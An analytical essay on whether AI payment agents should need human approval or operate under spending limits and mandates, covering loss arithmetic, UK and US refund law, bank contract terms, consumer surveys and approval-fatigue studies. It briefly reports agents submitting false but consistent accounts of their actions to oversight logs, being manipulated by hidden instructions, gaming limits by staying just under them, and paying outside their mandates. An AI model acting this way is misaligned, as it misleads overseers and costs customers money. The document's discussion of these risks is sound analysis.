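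A £20,000 top-up that the agent makes most weeks would go through without a flag. If the subsidiary had opened its account yesterday and the bank had just added it to the list, the £180,000 transfer would wait for the treasurer's approval. A transfer of £700,000 would exceed the daily limit, so the system would deny it. (These thresholds are invented, since each institution sets its own.) Flagging suits the £180,000 transfer only because the group can reverse it. For an instant payment to a stranger, a review that afternoon might find a mistake only after the money had gone.

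The pause is a more formal approval than many firms use today. Boksic quotes the paper's criticism that requests for human attention now typically arrive as an email alert or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no audit record. SAFR's log records the agent's submission, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the time taken at each stage.

The agent's submission is a weak point because it is the agent's own account of what it did. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could make an agent submit a false but consistent account. Boksic recommends an independent record of the agent's traffic, which Treblle, the company behind the article, sells. Fintech News Singapore reports that firms can either have the agent produce the record or use a gateway that intercepts its outgoing requests. A gateway may reduce the problem because it at least captures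 the payment that the agent actually requested.

Companies have already applied SAFR to treasury work, letting agents execute routine transactions within mandates, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). This is evidence that such checks are practical to build, but it does not show how many wrong payments they stop. Treasury is a favourable case because much of the money moves between accounts the company already owns. Hopper, in *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, asks how much of treasury has "earned the right to run without a human watching", and these internal transfers are an obvious place to start.

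### How much a fault can cost

Unlike approval above a threshold, limits let a customer calculate the most she could lose. Suppose an agent develops a fault and starts buying things nobody wants. If its spending is capped at £300 a day and she notices the fault after five days, she can lose at most £1,500.

Now suppose she has to approve any payment above £100 but has set no cumulative cap. The faulty agent makes forty payments of £90 in one day. None needs her approval, and she loses £3,600. If the agent continues at that rate for five days, she loses £18,000.

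Under a daily cap, the maximum loss is the cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. A mandate that expires after two days would reduce the £1,500 to £600. If the cap resets at midnight, a fault that runs from Monday noon to Saturday noon spans six calendar days and can cost £1,800. A cap on any 24-hour period would keep the loss to £1,500. If she gives three agents £300 a day each and all three share the fault, the loss can reach £4,500.

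A daily cap gives much less protection when it has to allow high-value payments. A cap that lets the builder's £12,000 invoice through has to be at least £12,000, and five days of faults could then cost £60,000. She would do better to keep the £300 cap for daily spending and treat the builder separately, either with a mandate for one payment to his usual account or by approving the invoice herself. The exposure argument is therefore strong for groceries and trains, but weak as a reason to stop approving the £12,000 payment.

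### Payments that obey every limit and are still wrong

The invoice that left out her £2,000 deposit met every term of the spring mandate, so software would have approved it every time. An agent can also learn to work right up to a limit. *DIR Governance*, a software project's web page, gives the example of an agent that may offer discounts of up to 15% and keeps customers happy by always offering 14.9%. It never breaks the rule, but over hundreds of decisions it ruins the business. A shopping agent with a limit of £850 might treat £849 as a good price.

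*Payment Execution Finality* describes cases in which a mandate exists but does not fit the payment. An agent authorized to pay invoices might use that authority for payroll, or an agent might resend an instruction through another payment provider. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that even if every transfer is within its own mandate, many agents built on similar models could strain the payment system by moving money at the same moment, a danger that no single customer can see.

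Supporters can answer some of this with more specific mandates, which can name a purpose, allow only one use, or require the invoice to match a purchase order. The homeowner's mandate could have required the agent to subtract earlier payments to the builder from his final bill, but she would have had to think of that in the spring. Some conditions also depend on facts that no software has. "Pay when the roof is finished" requires someone to look at the roof, or at least a surveyor's certificate that the software can check.

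Supporters of this view can also say that limits are meant to contain losses, not to catch every error. This is a fair defence of a £300 cap but a poor one of a £15,000 limit on a household's payments to its builder, because a loss that size could be most of the family's savings.

People may also set limits carelessly, which matters more than carelessly approving one payment because a limit affects every payment until somebody changes it. The homeowner might pick a round number, double it the first time a shop refuses her agent, and never lower it again. Davidovic and Tourpe note that consumers are not always clear about their financial goals or how much risk they want to take, which makes it hard for them to choose a figure.

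Supporters would reply that careful design can help people more with a one-time decision than with a daily one. A bank could suggest limits based on past spending, let customers lower them instantly, and delay any increase by a day. A company could apply the maker-checker rule to the mandate, with one employee drafting the limits and another approving them. Two people can reasonably spend an hour on a mandate that will cover a thousand payments, but not on each payment.

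Wide mandates are also hard to understand. Suppose the homeowner lets her agent "pay the household bills" up to £600 a month. She may not have considered whether that includes a parking fine, or a new broadband contract at £40 a month for two years. The contract fits easily within the monthly cap but commits her to £960. The trusted surface in AP2 can show her every condition she is signing, and she may still fail to foresee what the conditions allow. Davidovic and Tourpe call the distance between a broad permission and a specific instruction the "instruction gap", and they expect it to produce unexpected payments for account holders and disputes for payment firms. (If the agent goes outside the mandate altogether, there is the further question of who bears the loss.)

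One remedy would be for the bank to test a draft mandate on her payments from last year. Before she signs, it could list which payments the mandate would have let through and which it would have sent to her for approval. She would probably notice a missing energy bill faster in that list than in a set of rules. The list would not show her a forged invoice that arrives next year, and she might respond to any surprise by narrowing the mandate. The agent would then ask for her approval more often, which would be a nuisance for groceries but would hardly matter for payments to the builder.

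## The view that approval shifts losses to customers without protecting them

Suppose the homeowner's agent prepares the £12,000 transfer from a forged invoice. She does everything that supporters of approval ask: her phone shows the builder's name and an account number, and she taps "approve". The money still goes to a criminal, and her bank now has a record that she agreed to the payment, which it can use against her if she asks for a refund.

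Critics of approval argue from cases like this that the person approving a payment often can't tell whether it is right, but her approval counts as consent anyway. She then bears the loss and much of the blame, although she knew less than the companies involved. The homeowner sees only a name and a number, while the agent's developer can measure how often its model misreads invoices, and the bank receiving the money may see that the account opened last week and has already taken six large payments.

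### Where the argument comes from

Critics' best-known phrase, "moral crumple zone", comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system similarly absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude let the aircraft stall. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped the situation.

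The homeowner's position is similar in some ways, because software does most of the work and leaves her to make a decision. But she has full control over that decision, since she can always press "reject". She lacks information, though she could get some by ringing the builder. The comparison better fits the accounts employee with 80 payments to release before lunch.

Ben Green makes a broader case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them, an empirical claim that depends on how many errors reviewers catch. He also argues that the policies themselves do harm, because having a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He would require an agency,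 before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Under a similar rule, a bank would have to test its approval screen on real customers with forged invoices before relying on their approvals. Green's argument is stronger for government, though, because people rarely choose the algorithm that assesses their benefits, whereas the homeowner chose her agent.

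Asking customers to confirm a payment can do little to protect them, as an English case that didn't involve AI shows. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 in two transfers to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed it. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse her clear instructions, though it let her pursue a claim that the bank should have tried harder to recover the money.

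Many other victims approve the payments that harm them. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* puts the losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024 at more than $16.6 billion, much of it from impersonation and from scams that trick customers into approving payments. These losses show that approval often fails, but they don't include the scams that approval stopped.

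### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Refund rights depend heavily on whether the payment was authorised, meaning that the law treats the payer as having consented to it. Authorised payments usually carry weaker refund rights than unauthorised ones.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If a thief uses a consumer's card or password, the consumer loses at most $50, provided she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. The limit rises if she waits longer.

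However, if a customer gives someone her card or login, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, applies this rule to AI agents, so a transfer is presumed authorised even if the agent goes beyond what the customer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, has also acknowledged that the Act's limit on consumers' losses may not apply when agents are involved.

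In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised if the customer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank also has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the customer's phone isn't necessarily enough.

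The reimbursement scheme with the £85,000 cap covers victims of what UK rules call authorised push payment scams. Banks can deduct up to £100 from a claim, and they can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent unless she was vulnerable. The scheme applies only to transfers within the UK, so it would not have helped Philipp.

American companies have weaker protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs business payment orders and, according to Goodwin, all wire transfers. A bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a phone call. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even if nobody authorised the order. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from someone it trusted with payments nor from someone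 who got in through its own systems, which would be difficult if its own AI agent sent the order.

### One wrong transfer, three ways

In the forged invoice example, the £12,000 could have left the account in three ways. The homeowner might have approved the payment. The agent might have sent it without asking, under a mandate to pay builders' invoices of up to £15,000 to any account. Or the mandate might have allowed payments only to the builder's usual account, and the agent paid the new one anyway. This last case assumes that the limit existed only in the agent's app, so the bank couldn't enforce it. The table shows where each payer would probably stand with the bank. The American payers send the same sum in dollars by electronic transfer and have given the agent their login.

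| | Consumer in England | Consumer in the US | Company in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the customer | Authorised, but the scam scheme should return at least £11,900 | Authorised, so no refund under Regulation E | Bears the loss if the bank followed the security procedure |
| Sent within the mandate | Probably authorised, and unclear whether the scam scheme applies | Presumed authorised | Same |
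| Sent outside the mandate | Arguably unauthorised, so she may be due a refund | Still presumed authorised | Same |

For the American payers, approval makes almost no difference in a dispute with the bank. The consumer took on the risk when she handed over her login, before there was any payment to approve. The critics are therefore slightly wrong to say that approval shifts the loss to her.

A customer's approval could matter much more in a dispute with the company that provides the agent than in one with her bank. Goodwin considers the position between customers and banks largely settled, but not the position between customers and agent providers, which depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the user set but has a one-hour connection in which she has to clear customs and recheck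 her bags. She can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, but that argument would be harder to make if she had approved the itinerary.

In England, the homeowner might be better off approving the forged invoice herself than letting the agent pay it under a mandate. The scam scheme protects consumers whom a fraudster has deceived, but under the mandate she never saw the invoice, and the fraudster deceived only the software. Her bank could argue that she authorised the payment, so she can't claim a refund for an unauthorised one, and that nobody deceived her, so the scheme doesn't apply. Whether these arguments would succeed is unsettled.

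It is also uncertain who would bear the loss from the payment outside the mandate. The customer would say that she never consented to it. The bank might reply that the payment arrived with her credentials and in the form she had agreed, or that sharing her login was grossly negligent. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the British law firm Ashfords, argues that the real question in such disputes is whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority. An agent can exceed that authority even when its payment passes every authentication check.

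Critics' strongest UK example is a payment sent to the wrong account by mistake. Suppose an agent misreads one digit of an account number, the homeowner approves the draft payment, and £12,000 goes to a stranger. The reimbursement scheme for scam victims doesn't cover mistakes. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it normally has no duty to refund a payment that went to the account number in the instruction. If the stranger has spent the money, the homeowner may have to sue.

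Credit cards still give more protection. Goodwin explains that an agent's purchase in the US counts as authorised if the agent had even apparent authority, but the cardholder can still dispute the charge for goods she didn't accept, and the merchant usually bears the loss.

### Wells Fargo's terms

Wells Fargo wrote a strict version of this responsibility into its contract with customers, effective 24 November 2026. Its summary of the changes, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The agreement itself is firmer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new section under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", with no further verification. The customer alone is responsible for monitoring the agent, and the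 bank does not screen what agents do, even when someone has manipulated one with hidden instructions.

A customer who cuts off her agent must also tell the bank and keep evidence that she did so. Faisal reports that she remains responsible for the agent's actions until the bank hears from her.

Under this wording, she bears the loss whether she studied a payment for ten minutes or never saw it, and she gets no approval gate in return. The terms are closer to the problem Green describes, because they make her responsible for supervising software without any evidence that she can do it.

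The rule has a precedent in the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which made customers responsible for transactions by people they had let into their accounts, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". This is somewhat reasonable, because a bank can't know what a customer told the nephew who pays her bills. But she could sue the nephew, and the bank offers tools to limit what he can do, whereas she can't sue software, and its provider may have disclaimed liability in terms she never read.

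The new terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", according to Faisal. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers sign away its protections, so the bank can't use its contract to refuse a refund that Regulation E requires. But Regulation E may not require a refund if a customer gave the agent her login. Businesses have less protection because Regulation E's limits don't cover their accounts. The May agreement also requires binding arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions, so a customer who lost $12,000 would probably have to pursue her claim alone.

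Other banks have made similar changes. Citi now holds customers responsible even if someone hacks their agent, according to the Korean news site WikiTree (송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). The article also names JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens. Large US banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants, according to a Swedish report (Colliander (2026), *Bankerna*). Harsh terms for outside agents could make a bank's own assistant more attractive, although Wells Fargo also holds customers responsible for how people they give account access use the bank's AI tools.

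### Whether AI providers should pay

The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks that runs US payment systems, held a panel on these losses at its annual conference in November. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a principle that supports this position, which is to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A provider can see the same error across thousands of customers and fix it once, while each customer would have to discover it alone.

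But applying the rule requires knowing what the instructions were, and PYMNTS notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The rule also wouldn't help when an agent follows its instructions and the payment is still wrong, as with the forged invoice that fitted the broad mandate. Ashfords gives the example of a business agent that pays an invoice matching a purchase order while the company is disputing the goods. Ashfords argues that customers would struggle to trust agents if they bore every loss of this kind, but that useful automation could become uneconomic if providers bore every unexpected outcome.

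A payment may also involve an AI developer, an app provider, a wallet provider, a bank and a merchant, and each may describe itself in its contracts as only an intermediary. Ashfords warns that the customer can then find that every contract makes someone else responsible.

On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were looking at banks' liability policies for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. In August, the state's consumer protection agency, led by Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal consumer finance regulator, had announced a wider investigation of how businesses use AI, according to Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection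 agency will investigate AI* (2026). These inquiries do not mean that the banks' terms are unlawful. Financial services attorneys said in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Protections that work while the customer is asleep

Critics prefer safeguards that don't need the customer's attention, such as delayed settlement. Supporters of approval object that a hold only helps if somebody looks at the payment, but the bank could do that. Other victims might also report the same account during a day's delay. UK banks can already hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Holding every large payment to a new payee would be much more disruptive. If one in 500 of these payments is wrong, the policy delays 499 correct payments for each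 wrong one, and one of those may be for a house sale due to complete that day.

Another way to protect customers is to give them a right to take the money back, as with direct debits. A customer gives a company permission to collect money, and nobody approves each collection. Under the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, her bank must refund her immediately if the company takes the wrong amount. In the euro area, a consumer can reclaim even an authorised direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason.

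A similar refund right for agent payments would let the homeowner who paid a stranger recover the money. It would also let a dishonest customer take back £12,000 for a finished roof, and an honest builder might be afraid to spend the money on wages. Direct debits limit this problem because a bank vouches for each company that collects money and can reclaim refunds from it. A small builder may have no such arrangement, and a fraudster will have emptied the account, so somebody else would have to fund the refund.

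Banks can also check payments automatically. UK banks compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, which catches many changed account numbers. But if the bank only displays a warning, the protection again depends on the customer's attention. A bank could block mismatches, but it would also stop a legitimate payment to "Dave's Roofing" when the account belongs to David Jones.

Software that looks for unusual payments has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 large transfers, 200 of them wrong, and its software flags 60% of the wrong ones and 1% of the others. It stops 120 wrong payments and 998 correct ones, so about eight in nine of the payments it stops are correct. If the bank then asks customers about the stopped payments, it is relying on human approval again, but for 1,118 payments instead of 100,000. Agents may also make screening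 harder. Digital Transactions, a payments magazine, notes that banks now have to work out whether activity comes from the customer or her agent, since the two carry different risks.

Refund duties make a company bear the loss regardless of what the customer noticed, which also gives the company a reason to improve its other checks. Digital Transactions compares agent payments with earlier disputes over push payment scams and over refunds on Zelle, an American instant payment service. In those disputes, public pressure quickly changed assumptions about who is responsible.

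The usual objection to limiting customers' losses is that they will take less care. Suppose a homeowner's ten-minute call to her builder cuts the chance of a wrong £12,000 transfer from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The call saves her £12 on average if she bears the whole loss, but only 10p if she bears just £100 of it, in which case she may reasonably not bother.

The same calculation gives the bank a reason to act. If it bears the other £11,900, an automated check that cuts the risk by the same amount is worth £11.90 per transfer to it, and software can probably do that for much less. Critics can add that people who think they are paying their builder aren't thinking about their refund rights. American law has accepted some carelessness for decades. A consumer who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps Regulation E's limits on her liability when a thief uses it, and American banks still issue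 debit cards. A larger deduction for agent payments, say £500, would preserve more of the customer's incentive to be careful, but it would hurt poorer customers most.

Companies would also pass on the cost. A bank that had to refund every agent's mistake might charge for agent payments or block agents altogether, as several large banks began to do in October without any such duty. Merchants could lose too, and Goodwin warns that customers who simply dislike what an agent bought may report it as a failed delivery, and that merchants with too many disputes risk penalties or losing their payment processor.

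### Approval as consent and as evidence

Supporters of approval can accept most of these safeguards and still argue that consent is sometimes real. If the homeowner has read the invoice, inspected the roof and approved the £12,000 payment, and then decides that the tiles are the wrong shade of grey, her bank has little reason to reimburse her. The builder also needs to be able to rely on her approval before he pays his own suppliers.

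An approval record can also help the customer. If the screen showed the builder's usual account and the agent submitted a different one, the record is her best evidence against the agent's provider. Without an approval step, she might have only a chat history and her memory of what she wanted. Goodwin advises providers that a checkbox is not enough and that the record should show what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. That advice is meant to help companies defend themselves, which fits the critics' suspicions, but a customer could use the same record if she can get a copy. Ashfords also recommends that providers record why the system did or did not ask for confirmation.

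The UK scam scheme already refunds payments that customers authorised. Lawmakers could extend it to agents' errors. If an agent turned £1,200 into £12,000, its provider would then have to refund the difference even if the homeowner had approved the draft, unless the screen had shown her the correct figure beside the wrong one.

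## What customers say they want and how they behave

Even if approval protects customers poorly, a bank may offer it because customers won't use an agent otherwise. Visa and Mastercard expect people to want approval at first and to need it less as they gain experience. Surveys find that people prefer to be asked, though the preference is weaker than many headlines suggest. There is much less evidence on whether this preference lasts.

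### The survey for the Mills Review

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports an April 2026 survey by the research company Yonder of 5,026 people in the UK who have an everyday bank account, as about 98% of adults do. Each person read about three versions of one of five uses of AI, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts. Of those surveyed, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that only makes recommendations, 30% one that can also act but asks permission each time, and 20% one that acts alone on instructions or goals the customer has set in advance.

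Asking permission therefore raises the share of people willing to use an AI by only ten percentage points. That would still matter to a bank, because it means 50% more customers. But 56% of people said they would not use an AI that asked every time, and 5% said they definitely would.

The use closest to a payment was moving money between the customer's own accounts, for example to avoid an overdraft. The figures were 24% for AI making suggestions, 21% for acting with permission and 16% for acting without it. Permission therefore added five points, compared with 15 for managing insurance. Many people didn't want AI watching their accounts even to make suggestions, and an approval button doesn't address that objection.

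Everyone saw the versions in the same order, from least to most autonomous, which may have encouraged them to rate each one lower than the last. Someone who saw only the version with permission might have answered differently.

Yonder also asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their money. After a list of twelve options, 24% chose "none of the above", which Mills reports as saying that nothing would persuade them. Some of them may have wanted something that wasn't on the list, so the figure probably overstates how many people could not be persuaded. No option offered approval of each action. The closest was an easy way to opt out or speak to a human, which 22% chose. More people chose clear rules to protect customers if something went wrong (32%) and a proven record of accuracy (30%).

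People seem to expect asking permission to help more with mistakes than with fraud. When the AI asked first, people who expected fewer mistakes outnumbered those who expected more by six points, but when it acted alone, those who expected more led by 13 points. For scams, those who expected more led in both cases, by ten points with permission and 19 without. The distinction is fairly realistic, since a homeowner is more likely to spot an extra zero than a well-forged invoice.

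FCA researchers had also run eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March, whose participants varied in age and experience with AI. Participants liked AI that explained or compared things, but wanted to make the decisions themselves. One would not give it "complete autonomy" but might allow it in some areas. Mills describes their views as tentative and sometimes contradictory, and many participants assumed that safeguards already existed. Eight groups are too few to show how common these views are, and participants were reacting to examples of future services rather than to agents they had used.

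### How the question changes the answer

Other surveys appear to find far more demand for approval, including three that deal directly with agents and money: a survey of bank customers by the consultancy Deloitte, Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract*, and Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*.

| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result | Commercial interest |
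|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 5,026 UK account holders | Using an AI that acts with permission each time | 30% would | None obvious, as a regulator commissioned it |
| Deloitte | Almost 2,600 US bank customers | An agent acting on their finances without approval | 83% would feel anxious | Deloitte advises banks |
| Blackbox | 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan | Human approval before an agent acts | 77% prefer it, and 47% want to approve every financial transaction | Sumsub, which sells identity checks, commissioned it |
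| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada | An agent paying autonomously, even within limits set in advance | Three-quarters are uncomfortable | Forrester sells research to companies |

Deloitte's 83% and the FCA's 30% are compatible, because a customer can dislike the idea of an agent that acts without approval and also not want to use one that asks for it. Deloitte recommends that banks build in customer approvals, but its question measured anxiety about agents acting without them. The FCA's question is a better guide to how many people would sign up.

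In the Blackbox survey, 77% of respondents preferred approval and 47% wanted to approve every financial transaction, so at least 30% wanted some approval but not for every payment. That group might be content with approval by exception. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, though, since Blackbox classed only 24 of the 1,050 respondents as sceptics.

Most of Forrester's respondents were uncomfortable with autonomous payment even when they could set spending limits and rules themselves, which counts against replacing approval with limits. The few who accepted some autonomous payment mostly had in mind purchases that were routine, cheap or subject to strict rules. Forrester's public summary gives no sample size, so it is hard to tell how precise the "three-quarters" figure is.

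The same people can give very different answers depending on how a question is worded. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an AI complete the purchase. Companies can quote whichever figure helps them sell their product, whether that is a shopping agent or a safeguard.

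Much of the conflict between headlines about AI shopping agents arises because surveys ask about different tasks. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* draws on a survey of 2,299 US adults. Gartner (2026), a research company, surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that no more than 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even for things like household supplies. "Shopping" can include searching and comparing, which people readily hand over, whereas Gartner asked about the decision to buy.

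Making the payment themselves may matter more to shoppers than the FCA survey suggests. Chain Store Age, a retail magazine, reports on an Accenture survey in which 32% would let an agent choose what to buy within set boundaries if they made the payment themselves. Only 9% would let the agent complete purchases alone. This 23-point gap is more than twice the gap in the FCA survey, although the two Accenture options differ in more than who pays.

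Sponsors can influence survey results just by choosing what to ask. In a survey commissioned by Sumsub, 78% said a "Verified AI Agent" feature would increase their trust, but they gave up nothing by agreeing. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to shops, found that 55% of 2,000 US and UK consumers were uncomfortable with agents buying for them, according to Digital Transactions' *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments* (2026). Russell reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents to the same survey expected strong safeguards, such as fingerprint checks or one-time passwords, for every transaction. Few people would refuse protection that had no drawbacks, and the survey question didn't measure how they would feel after entering dozens of passwords in a month.

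Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) reports that more than half of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but concludes that consumers will "guard their wallets". This conclusion deserves more weight because it runs against the interest of Visa, which wants agents to pay with its cards.

### Which tasks people want to approve

General questions about "AI agents" leave respondents to imagine the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) instead asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about specific tasks. Each person was given nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

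In personal finance, most people wanted the AI to do part of the task, while 17.0% wanted it to do all of it and 18.7% wanted it to do none. Across all 45 tasks, those shares were slightly lower, at 15.0% and 16.0%. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. But how much collaboration they thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they would hand over, after adjusting for trust and other factors. Someone may want an agent to do nearly all the work and still want to take part.

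The researchers also asked people who wanted at least some help how the AI should do the task. Many described an AI that works mostly independently but leaves the final decision to a person, such as an agent that finds an appointment but asks before confirming it. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and emphasise it in their conclusions. However, only 8.8% of the usable answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did, compared with the 77% of people who preferred approval when Blackbox asked about it directly. Some of the difference comes from the tasks, since few people need to approve a packing list. People who asked for "help" may also have assumed that they would take the last step themselves. Even so, people seem much less likely to mention approval unprompted than to endorse it when someone suggests it.

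None of the five finance tasks involved sending a payment. The closest was managing subscriptions, where a renewal costs money. The participants were also unusually keen on AI (62% had a positive attitude towards it), and they judged descriptions rather than working agents.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech each spent about 45 minutes using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They used it to find a date in some documents, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

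Students wanted approval most for the email task, where the wish for approval averaged 4.65, compared with between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Trust was also lowest for the email. The agent had sent it without showing a preview, which all 20 students mentioned as a risk, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The study calls this reaction "delegation regret": people accept the result but regret that the agent acted without their authority. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused for human review.

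Participants wanted approval least for the assignment task, even though submitting the wrong file could hurt a student's grade. This may be because the agent only identified the file and left the student to submit it. The researchers suggest that people want approval most when an action is irreversible and other people will see it. They acknowledge that the email differed from the assignment in several ways, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

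People might care more about approving a £50 bank transfer to a stranger than a £500 card purchase they can dispute. If so, a threshold based only on the amount would miss some payments that customers want to approve. But this extrapolates from a study in which students sent messages through a test account, with no money at risk. The agent had also just surprised them by not asking for approval, which probably raised their scores.

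### When a banker has the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks that tested how human involvement affects trust. Customers decided whether to invest in personal loans, and an AI model estimated each borrower's risk of default. In the first stage, 27 bankers judged a set of loans, saw the AI's risk assessment and then made their final recommendations.

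In the second stage, customers at two branches in autumn 2021 decided whether to invest in ten real loans, received advice on each, and decided again. The researchers randomly gave some customers the AI's own advice and others the advice that bankers had settled on with the AI's help. A third group received the bankers' advice without hearing about the AI. Customers had €100 to invest in each loan. To encourage careful choices, a lottery paid at least a tenth of them based on one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 customers.

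Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had the final say than when it came from the AI alone. Yet the bankers had not made the advice significantly more accurate. The AI and the bankers were each right about seven of the ten loans that customers saw. Customers who hadn't heard about the AI followed the bankers' advice about as often, so customers seem to have been responding to the banker rather than to the combination of banker and AI.

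The effect was clear for riskier loans but not statistically significant for safer ones. In a later online experiment with 100 people, the researchers gave both groups the same advice and accuracy figure. They attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, the comfort of having a person involved.

This comfort benefited customers in the experiment because the advice was reasonably good, and those who received the bankers' version had higher payoffs. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could harm customers where the AI is unreliable.

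Customers made the final decision in every group, and the human in the loop was a bank employee, so the experiment does not show whether people want to approve payments. The experiment is more relevant to a bank that labels a draft payment "checked by our team". The homeowner might approve the £12,000 transfer more readily because of the label, even if the team had missed the changed account number.

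### Whether the wish for approval lasts

Most evidence about experience with AI compares people who have used it with people who haven't. In the FCA survey, 40% of people who had used AI would use a version that asks permission and 28% would use one that acts alone. They were more willing than the general public to use either version, but asking permission made slightly more difference to them, adding 12 percentage points compared with ten for the public. Deloitte found that 60% of people who had used generative AI tools trusted their accuracy, compared with 19% of those who hadn't. Experience may build trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to try it. Only a study that follows the same people over time could separate these two effects.

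Some surveys ask people to predict how they would react to an agent's success or mistake. In the Accenture survey, 31% said that a successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents if there were protections such as an instant override. Blackbox asked about a costly mistake, such as an agent booking a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. In that case, 55% said they would keep the agent but limit it to non-financial tasks, 31% would keep using it for everything, and 14% would stop using it. These answers are weak evidence because people are often poor at predicting what they will do after losing money.

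Records of behaviour are better evidence than surveys, but they don't yet include much about approval. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT and Gemini interactions from 6,304 users in the US and India. People mostly wanted financial information or help with a judgement, and rarely asked the chatbot to carry out a financial task. This fits the surveys, but it may partly be because the chatbots often couldn't make payments. Alipay's 120 million AI payments in one week suggest that people will pay through an AI when the service is convenient and the sums are small, though the total doesn't show how closely customers looked at each payment.

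The nearest evidence on approval itself comes from software development, where people review agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The changes they reviewed did not get smaller. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, in which case approving more of it was reasonable.

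In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), developers who use coding agents said they became less careful as they got used to the tools. They accepted familiar prompts without much thought, and sometimes didn't review the work at all when they were short of time. Claude Code, a coding tool, introduced an automatic mode partly to reduce approval fatigue.

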